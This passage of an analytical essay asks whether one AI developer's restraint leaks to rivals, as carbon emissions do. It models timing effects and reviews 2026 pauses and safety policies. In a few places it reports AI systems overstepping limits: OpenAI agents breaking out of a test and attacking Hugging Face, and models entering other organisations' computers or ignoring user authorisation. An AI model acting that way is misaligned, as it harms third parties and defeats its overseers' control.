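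A developer that holds back can also help its rivals deliberately, by giving them its safety methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that a developer can drop out of the race and still share safety research with everyone. This resembles a clean technology that spreads abroad, but better safety methods can also make rivals feel safe enough to hurry. In one of Gan's scenarios, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the developers kept to their old pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Rivals in this scenario become both faster and safer, so we can't judge from their speed alone whether the help was a mistake.

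### When the first system arrives

Carbon leakage is measured in tonnes of emissions, but restraint by an AI developer mostly changes when capabilities appear. The *first-arrival shift* is how much later the world's first system with a given capability appears because one developer held back. It matters because the dangers of a new capability can begin with the first system that has it, whoever built it.

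Budolfson objects that a driver who stays at home only delays a catastrophe. This objection fails for emissions because every tonne not emitted lowers the final total. AI capability doesn't add up in this way. If developer A never builds a system and developer B builds an equivalent one, the world has the capability from the day B finishes.

Suppose that developer A would have finished first and developer B three weeks later, but A delays by six weeks. If B keeps to its schedule, the first system arrives three weeks later than it would have without the delay. If B speeds up by one week in response, the first system arrives only two weeks later than it would have.

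Four of A's six weeks were lost, one to leakage and three because A's lead was short. A could have gained three weeks, so the leakage is one third.

In general, if A delays by d weeks, has a lead of l weeks, and the next developer finishes s weeks sooner in response, then

$$\text{first-arrival shift} = \min(d,\; l - s)$$

A negative s means that the next developer slows down. With a delay of six weeks and a lead of three, the formula gives:

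| B's response | First-arrival shift |
|---|---|
| Slows down by one week | 4 weeks later |
| Keeps to its schedule | 3 weeks later |
| Speeds up by one week | 2 weeks later |
| Speeds up by four weeks | 1 week earlier |

In the last case, B finishes before A would have without restraint, so A's restraint makes the technology arrive sooner. This is equivalent to a leakage rate above 100%, and it requires B to be close behind A already and to speed up a lot in response.

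If A delays by only two weeks, B's one-week response doesn't matter, because B still finishes no earlier than A. Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead", and observes that it gains only as much time as the lead allows. To gain more time, A needs others to hold back too. If a third developer, C, is four weeks behind A, and A and B both delay by six weeks, the first system arrives four weeks late, when C finishes. B's cooperation adds one week to the three that A could have gained alone.

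Restraint by a developer that isn't in the lead may not change the date of the first arrival. If C gives up altogether, A still finishes on time, and might finish early if it gets C's chips. In Gan's model, all three developers are level, so restraint by one would not change the date if the other two carried on as before. But they respond by slowing to 35%, which by the paper's formula delays the first arrival by about two months, from 18 months to 20.

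Chinese developers that rely on distillation are usually too far behind to be the first to reach a capability that A holds back. Losing A's outputs may delay them without changing when the first developer reaches it.

In practice, nobody knows the lead to within a week. A rival three weeks behind today might also take more or less than three weeks to reach the point where A stopped, depending on its computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement to pause between a leading country and a follower that might cheat. If the follower can't copy anything, the agreement holds only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead when both have equal computing power, or at least 4.9 months ahead when the follower has a quarter as much.

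It also matters whether A delays training or only release. If A trains the model on schedule but keeps it in-house, the first system still exists by the original date. Outsiders get access later and followers have less to copy, but anything that can go wrong inside A's data centres can still go wrong just as early.

### Who arrives first, and how many follow

Carbon leakage can exceed 100% when the replacement plant is dirtier, and one AI developer's restraint can similarly increase risk when a less careful developer gets ahead. Suppose A's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and B's a 15% chance. A delays by six weeks, and B hurries and finishes first, two weeks after A would have. If only the first system matters, perhaps because its owner gets too far ahead for later ones to make a difference, A's restraint has raised the risk from 10% to 15%. The rest of the world has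 had two more weeks to prepare, but B has had one week less to work on safety.

Now suppose that every system can cause a disaster, whether or not it came first. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster without the delay is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%. If A uses its six weeks to cut its risk from 10% to 5%, that chance falls to about 19%, even though the less careful developer arrived first.

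Gan's model is of the second kind because a catastrophe can start at any of the three developers. When one holds back almost completely, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. About 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the restrained developer adding almost no danger of its own, and only about four from its rivals moving more slowly. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario, so the division between the two effects is more useful than the totals. A rule binding all three to the same restraint would cut the risk to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves only about a quarter of that reduction.

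The number of developers with a capability therefore matters, as well as when the first one gets it. A developer in third place may not be able to delay the first system at all, but if it stays out, there is one fewer system that could be stolen, misused or badly controlled. Having fewer competitors may also slow the race. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four, because each developer races harder when it has more rivals.

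### Catching up later

A developer that pauses may later make up part of the delay. Its computing power can keep growing during the pause, and it can use ideas that others publish in the meantime. Gan assumes that each developer's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Under that assumption, a developer that halves the share of computing power it uses for research takes 22.1 months to finish instead of 18.

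The delay caused by a pause depends heavily on its timing. If a developer in Gan's model stops research for the first six months and then carries on as planned, it finishes only about 2.4 months late, because it does all the work with more chips. If it stops for six months after month 15, it finishes about 5.2 months late, because there is little work left for the extra chips to speed up. So an early pause may delay the finish much less than it seems to, though a developer could still use all six months for safety research.

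A fast catch-up is also dangerous, because new capabilities may arrive closer together than they would have without the pause. One of Carlsmith's worries about restraint is that progress could build up and harm a civilisation that hasn't adapted to it. The danger is greatest if the developer keeps buying chips throughout the pause and uses them all for training when it ends. But chips the developer keeps can't also go to its rivals, so a given chip may speed up either the developer's later return or its competitors' progress now.

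## What happened in 2026 when AI developers held back?

Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models or postponed training in 2026, and a competitor usually released something soon afterwards. Most of these releases were probably under way before the restraint began, because a frontier model takes months to build, so the sequence is weak evidence of capability leakage.

A developer that holds back can also lose sales, or its lead, to rivals that keep to their plans. If developer B wins $500 million of business from developer A with a model it had long planned to release, that counts as leakage only if B spends the money on finishing its next model sooner. This induced acceleration is much harder to observe than a lost customer or a lost lead.

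### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a closed programme.

Amodei gave a fuller account in October, in a post on X defending Anthropic's record. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

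Anthropic had a large lead to give up in programming, but almost none on difficult science questions. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reproduces the scores that Anthropic published on 7 April. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Mythos scored 77.8%, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On problems from the American mathematical olympiad, Mythos scored 97.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. On the science questions, Gemini was 0.2 points behind Mythos.

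Meta released Muse Spark, its first frontier model under a new head of AI, one day after Anthropic announced Mythos. Within weeks, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. The institute had used the same attack to test Mythos. If Anthropic had Mythos in February, its lead on this task was perhaps three months, and it lost that lead before the wait ended in June.

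Neither company appears to have been reacting to Anthropic's decision. Meta had only a day, which is too little time to build a model. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, on 24 March, two weeks before the Mythos announcement. R&D World reports that OpenAI wanted the chips partly for an unreleased model called Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as a new pretrained model, meaning one built from scratch rather than by improving an old one. GPT-5.5 was probably Spud under its final name. If so, OpenAI had made its main investment in the model before Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos.

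OpenAI could still have changed the release date because Mythos was off the market. It might have released sooner to win customers who wanted the strongest available model, or later to allow more testing, since it faced less competition. Either would be a real response, but it would move the release by days or weeks, whereas training the model took months.

It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's restraint was voluntary. R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power probably contributed to the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped its subscribers from running Claude through outside agent software, and an Anthropic manager explained that the company had to manage its capacity carefully. Its main website had been up for 98.73% of the previous 90 days, which means about 27 hours of disruption. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to the public in April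 anyway, part of the wait wasn't restraint, just as an oil company isn't showing restraint when it gives up a well it was about to close.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar point about Anthropic's general record in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits the company with some decisions that cost it money, but thinks circumstances forced its decisions in other cases.

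Whatever its motive, Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos but didn't delay its creation, so the first-arrival shift was zero. Any benefit went to the partners, who had some time to repair their software before everyone else got a model that could attack it. GPT-5.5 may have shortened that time, but a test of a model's abilities doesn't show whether the public version will help a stranger attack software, because the developer may block such requests.

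### A suspension that Anthropic didn't choose

In June Anthropic suspended another model, Claude Fable 5, under pressure from the US government. This doesn't count as restraint in the sense used here, because Anthropic did not decide for itself to hold back. Anthropic continued the model line and had reached Fable 5.2 by November.

For measuring leakage, though, an imposed suspension has the advantage that a government is less likely than the company to pick a moment that suits the company. A company that chooses when to pause may do so when it has little to lose, perhaps because it has few chips to spare or knows that its rivals are busy with something else. Its rivals' behaviour afterwards then reflects the timing as well as the pause. But unlike a voluntary pause, an imposed suspension may also warn rivals that their own models could be next, making them more cautious for a reason unrelated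 to competition.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its training. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which OpenAI started on 28 August.

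Meta, meanwhile, released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (August 2026). OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, so the announcement can't have prompted the release. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, but said that Meta had itself held back a Muse model.

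Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised. The report came out on 28 September, and two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially for a restricted group of users.

Google could have changed its press release in two days, but it must have trained Argon months earlier. OpenAI may still have lost sales because of the timing, since a customer choosing a model in October could compare Argon with GPT-6 Astra but not with its successor, GPT-6.1. Any such loss would be the extra business that GPT-6.1 would have won over GPT-6. That is much less than OpenAI's total revenue, and no one has published a figure for it.

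The summer's incidents also make it hard to tell how any developer responded to another. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported, since July, that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had prohibited. Anthropic's own models got into other organisations' computers. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. So several developers had the same reason to slow down at about the same time. If OpenAI's pause led Anthropic to speed up by a week while Anthropic's own incidents slowed it by two, an observer would see only a one-week slowdown and conclude that OpenAI's pause had caused no leakage.

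### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic's most discussed act of restraint was to delay training a new model, which doesn't exist yet. It first disclosed the decision in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, gives the filing date as 26 October and quotes Anthropic as saying it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

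On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions.

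Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also built computing clusters with very restricted access for its most sensitive models. The transfers also slow capability research, as long as the people who moved don't return to it soon, and none of them has gone to a competitor.

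How much time this gains is disputed, even leaving rivals aside. According to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei concedes in a footnote that Anthropic's smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the delay, though far from all of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) suggests a far smaller gain, citing a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

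Two or three days out of 42 is about 6%. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is writing about the date of one model and Lifland about the date of certain capabilities. A developer can start a training run six weeks late and spend those weeks finding better methods, which then make the run more productive. If Lifland is roughly right, most of the delay disappears even if rivals do nothing, so this isn't leakage, although the result for the rest of the world is similar.

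Lifland expects a larger effect from a less-noticed rule that Anthropic announced at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's median forecast is that, if Anthropic kept to this rule while AI took over more and more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to each new model.

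### Gemini 4 Neon, and what it can't show

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker also quotes a commentator who said that Google may be achieving self-improving AI while Amodei wants the government to stop it.

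Neon came out 23 days after the S-1 and 12 days before the essay. Even if someone at Google read the filing on the first day and decided to take advantage, three weeks would hardly be enough to train a frontier model. Google could have moved the release slightly earlier, but this would affect when people got access to a finished model, not how soon Google could build one.

Neon also didn't replace the model that Anthropic postponed. Pretraining for that model was due to begin in November, so it would not have been on sale that month, and its absence can't have sent any customers to Google then. If rivals do gain from the delay, they will gain in 2027, when the model arrives later than planned, so the leakage would not show up in the autumn's releases.

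Amodei also announced in his essay that Anthropic was postponing the general release of new frontier models, which it could have sold, until it gets better at detecting misuse. This can reduce sales immediately. But Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had new models to buy in the meantime.

The one-day shift in spending between developers on OpenRouter is weak evidence of lost sales. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, and its customers can switch models by changing a line of code. They often try a new model for a day out of curiosity. Large companies, which mostly sign contracts with the developers themselves, switch far less easily and hardly appear in OpenRouter's figures. A shift that lasted for months and also appeared in those contracts would be much stronger evidence of lost sales,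 but we would still have to find out what the developer that gained them did with the money.

Investors, at least, did not leave Anthropic for its rivals. The company disclosed the delay in October and raised $81 billion in November, in what WPXI calls the largest initial public offering on record. On the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose 15.9%. The rise doesn't prove that investors like restraint, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, according to Tech Trenches. Investors might also have paid more for a company that had delayed nothing.

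### How far apart are the developers?

How much a six-week delay matters depends on who is behind and by how much. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. He has an interest in making his company's sacrifice look large, but other estimates of the gaps between developers are similar. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind.

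One case from 2026 also lets us estimate the lag on a particular skill. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had Mythos in February, so the gap was about eight months.

| Gap | Estimate | Six weeks as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading American developers (Amodei) | A few months, here taken as three | 46% |
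| From American to Chinese models (Amodei) | 6 to 12 months | 12–23% |
| From the frontier to open-weight models (Epoch AI) | About 3 months | 46% |
| From Mythos to GLM-5.3, at software exploits | About 8 months | 17% |

Epoch AI's figure and Amodei's measure different things, so they can differ even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI combines scores on many public tests, and a follower can do well on those before it can match the leader at long and difficult work. Epoch AI's estimate is also a year older. The eight-month lag for GLM-5.3 fits Amodei's range, but it is counted from when Anthropic had its own model privately. Counted from June, when the public could use that model, the lag was only about four months.

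If Anthropic fell six weeks behind its schedule and nobody else changed theirs, it could lose nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google. Chinese developers would gain far less ground on the American frontier, and none if another American company was in front. So a delay of this length gives Anthropic a good commercial reason to worry, but it doesn't come close to handing the technology to an authoritarian state.

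Small gaps also make leakage harder to recognise. When competitors are three months apart, one of them will almost always release something within a few weeks of another's pause, whether or not it is responding to that pause.

### Can outsiders verify a pause?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. No outsider saw the original date in November, and none will see pretraining begin in January. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is good enough to go ahead.

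The objection is strong, but the S-1 weakens it a little. Misleading investors in a prospectus is a serious legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing also came before or around the time training was supposed to start, so Anthropic didn't invent the delay at the end of November to explain why it was running late. But the filing can't establish the reason for the delay. If the chips had arrived late or the data had not been ready, Anthropic might have had to wait until January anyway.

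Restraint is harder to check than a cut in emissions. Researchers have tracked the emissions of individual cement and steel plants by satellite, and a country's fuel use appears in its customs and tax records. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic exempts safety research. An outsider would have to know the purpose of each experiment, and an experiment can have more than one. Finding out why a model ignores instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful.

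The best prospect is to give outsiders access to developers' internal data and staff. According to WPXI, the AI evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outsider with that sort of access could compare the planned and actual dates of a training run and see how the chips were used in between.

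Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Mowshowitz thinks the access has so far fallen short of that promise. He attributes this to the expense and nuisance of letting in outsiders while protecting trade secrets, and doesn't accuse the developers of hiding misconduct. But a training schedule is a valuable trade secret, so a developer would be especially reluctant to show the information needed to verify a pause.

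Even with full access, an evaluator could confirm only that Anthropic planned to start in November and started in January. Complex projects often slip, so the evaluator could not confirm that Anthropic would have started in November if it had cared less about safety.

### Restraint that rivals copied

Some developers responded with more caution. In September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the closest parallel in the record to a climate policy spreading from one country to others. However, the pledge may improve safety without delaying any model, so it is better evidence that rivals copy easy precautions than that they copy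 a slower pace.

Elon Musk, who also endorsed Amodei's essay, similarly thought that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Limits on release did become more common in 2026. A week after the Mythos announcement, Big Technology reported that OpenAI planned to offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners, and asked whether calling a model dangerous had become a way of advertising it. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, or it may have reached the same conclusion by assessing its own product. The difference matters for measuring leakage because only the first would be a response to Anthropic's restraint.

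Amodei thinks imitation works through hiring. When researchers join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. If he is right, restraint can attract staff and would put pressure on rivals through the labour market. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. There are no published figures on how often this happens.

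### What data would identify leakage?

To measure induced acceleration, we would need to know what rivals were planning before they heard about the restraint. Release dates are a poor guide because they come at the end of a long process and companies move them for many reasons. The most useful record would be each rival's internal schedule from the week before the announcement, with the planned start and end of its training runs. A later version of the same schedule would show whether the rival had moved anything to an earlier date. Chip orders and job offers would help explain how it did so.

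The whole field is getting faster, so comparing a rival's speed before and after a competitor's pause can't show how much the pause contributed. If other developers have sped up as METR says Anthropic has, any of them will look faster after the pause. A comparison group would help, as it does in studies of carbon prices. Suppose that after developer A pauses, the companies that compete with it for customers and staff finish their models three weeks earlier than forecasters had expected, while developers that hardly compete with it finish two weeks early. The general acceleration would then account for two of the three weeks, and A's pause for at most one.

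A good comparison group would be hard to find, because frontier developers buy from the same few chip makers and recruit the same people. A pause by one could affect them all, much as cheaper oil affects countries with and without a carbon price, and the comparison would then miss part of the leakage. It might be better to compare progress across skills. When Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its cyber abilities, rivals who wanted to exploit the gap had most to gain from improving at cybersecurity. If they improved faster at cybersecurity than at mathematics or biology, relative to the trend in each, that would suggest leakage. But they might also have improved their cyber abilities to defend themselves, since Mythos had just revealed how vulnerable everyone's software was.

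The number of cases is a further obstacle. Imagine that forecasters can predict a rival's release date with a typical error of three weeks, and that a pause speeds the rival up by one week. A single release says almost nothing about an effect that small. Averaged over n releases, the typical error falls to

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ weeks}$$

and researchers would normally want the effect to be about twice the error before they trusted it. That takes 36 releases. Four rivals with four major releases a year each would need more than two years to supply them, and every one would have to follow a comparable pause by somebody else. In 2026 there were only a handful of pauses, and they differed in length, in motive and in what the developer withheld.

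Training schedules would therefore be better evidence of leakage than release dates, since a company that moves up a training run because a competitor has paused will probably say so in its planning documents. One such document could establish a case of leakage that public data would not reveal. Embedded evaluators can record these plans and keep them confidential. But evaluators at the company that pauses see only that company's plans, and any evidence of leakage will be at its competitors.

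## Do the moral arguments about emissions carry over to AI developers?

Nobody has shown that one developer's pause made another speed up. But Anthropic and OpenAI both take their rivals' conduct into account in their safety policies, so the idea that someone else will go ahead anyway now affects what each company promises.

### What the policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect.

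Anthropic explains its reasons in a later revision from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones. It recommends the stricter ones to the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

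The two lists differ most for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system wouldn't make anyone, even a team backed by a major state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports on the risks. A company could do all of this without being able to show that the system is safe.

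Anthropic still promises to delay such a system in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it is far ahead. If every competitor with a comparable system can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but neither statement commits it to pause as the earlier policy did.

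OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company lower its requirements for a given kind of danger if a rival releases a model that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

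The two companies put the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has proof that a rival has acted. Anthropic's promise about a lead applies only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable system. Rivals keep their schedules secret, so Anthropic will seldom have that evidence. OpenAI's rule is closer to the court decisions on coal, which required anyone who claimed that other mines would supply the coal instead to show it.

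### Marginal risk

A developer may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis". If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must join the chief executive in approving the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

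The argument works fairly well for misuse. If a criminal can already get help from developer B's unguarded model, the same help from developer A's model adds little. It works badly for models that escape their developers' control, because B's failure to control its system doesn't make A's any safer. Suppose each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 10% with B's system alone and 19% with both, so A's system adds nine percentage points, nearly its full 10%.

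Even with misuse, the baseline can rise gradually. If ten models come out one after another, and each raises the yearly chance of a major attack by half a percentage point above what the earlier ones made possible, together they add five points. Yet every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. The same is true in Glover's example of bandits who each take one bean from every plate.

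Simultaneous releases create a different problem. If developers A and B release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing while the other's remained available, even though together they created the whole danger.

A fixed baseline prevents the creep. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, judges how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons similarly uses the best models of 2023. This comparison shows how dangerous a model is, but a developer also needs to know how much good it would do to withhold the model now that others exist. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the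 total risk.

### Too small to matter, or certain to be replaced?

The insignificant-difference argument hardly applies to frontier developers because there are far fewer of them than Sunday drivers. If five developers impose equal risks, each is responsible for about a fifth of the total. The argument applies better to their employees and customers, since one engineer among thousands may reasonably doubt that resigning would change anything. But the reply about expected harm applies to engineers as much as to drivers.

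The no-difference argument carries over better, because rivals are building similar systems. But it excuses only the harm they would have caused anyway. If developer B would finish three weeks after developer A, the argument doesn't excuse the risk A creates during those three weeks, or the extra risk of having two such systems instead of one. A also needs evidence that B would finish, not just that B is trying.

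Developers can also influence their rivals, whereas George, the chemist with the weapons job, could say nothing that would stop the other chemist. Sam Altman, for example, agreed to let in outside evaluators after Amodei had done so. Rendall notes that if someone could have dissuaded others from causing a harm, we may blame her for causing it, even if they would otherwise have done so in her place. A developer that says its rivals will go ahead regardless should therefore at least have tried to persuade them not to.

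People who believe in side constraints don't accept what rivals would do as an excuse. Carlsmith mentions a similar motive for dropping out of the AI race: a developer might find it unacceptable to destroy humanity itself, even if someone else is going to. But a developer imposes a risk of death rather than certain death, as an airline does on the people it flies over, so this view needs a limit on the risk that anyone may impose. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to expect safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power and commercial flight, approved by a neutral third party. If that is the right standard, a developer that can't meet it should stop, whatever its rivals do.

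### Who keeps the money?

Rendall's argument about unjust enrichment fits AI developers well. A developer that goes ahead because others would is still paid for putting people at risk. If it had stopped, its rivals might have imposed the same risk, but they would have received the money.

An obvious objection is that the public also gains from AI. Rendall compares unjust enrichment with exploitation, where workers may be better off with the job but still get less than they deserve. Similarly, someone who finds a chatbot useful every day may gain overall but still bear an unfair share of the risk.

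Suppose a developer can make $30 billion by racing, or $20 billion by selling only systems it can show are safe. Under Rendall's principle, it owes up to $10 billion. A company that spends more than it earns has no profit to give up, but its founders and investors may have grown rich as its shares rose.

The company could spend the $10 billion on safety research, provided that it wouldn't have done the research anyway and that others can use the results. Ordinary precautions don't count. eWeek reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. This monitoring costs money and may lower the risk, but it is part of doing dangerous work properly.

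Supporting regulation costs less, though it may reduce future profits. It can even help the developer's business if the rules are harder on smaller competitors, so it is a sacrifice only if the rules would restrict the developer's own work. Anthropic's policy is to report its advocacy when it relies on marginal risk, which fits Rendall's idea that people who use the no-difference excuse take on another duty. But the policy sets no minimum amount of advocacy, so a few meetings with officials might satisfy it.

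Compensation is suitable for harms after which someone is still there to claim it, such as damage to a company whose network an AI agent has broken into. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should remain liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws. Rendall's principle is stricter, since even a careful developer may profit from risks it imposes on others.

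Neither approach can compensate anyone after a catastrophe that kills everybody, so for that risk the developer has to spend the money on prevention. Rendall recommends prevention for climate change too, but an emitter can pay to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide for each tonne emitted. No one knows what it would cost to lower the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The $10 billion is based on the developer's gain, so spending it may reduce the risk by far less than the developer's work has increased it.

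### Shares of what?

Scientists can estimate how much more carbon humanity may emit, and philosophers can argue about how to divide it, but there is no agreed quantity of AI restraint to divide. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested a possible starting point. Altman and Greg Brockman want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, together with other tests.

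OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Even with a perfect measure, a capability limit would apply to each developer separately, like a speed limit, whereas a carbon budget is a total that countries share. If one state misses its cuts, others can make up for it, because a tonne saved in one place offsets a tonne emitted in another. But if one developer goes far beyond a capability limit, the others can't make up for it by staying further below. The debate about taking up the slack therefore has little relevance to capability limits. It applies better to protective work. If two of five developers do no safety research, the other three can do more, and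 Murphy and his critics would disagree about whether they have to.

We could try to divide a budget of risk instead. If the public accepted a 1% total chance of disaster, each of five developers could have 0.2 percentage points. But the risk would be almost impossible to measure, and dividing it assumes that a company is entitled to a share. Countries have a claim to some emissions because their people need energy to live, but no company has a comparable need to build a frontier model.

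### Going first

Whether a developer should hold back before its rivals do depends partly on how they would respond. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to go slowly if the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes.

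To see what follows, we have to say how much each outcome is worth to your country. Suppose that survival is worth 100 if your country wins, 50 if the other wins and 75 if neither rushes, while extinction is worth 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are then:

| | The other goes slowly | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
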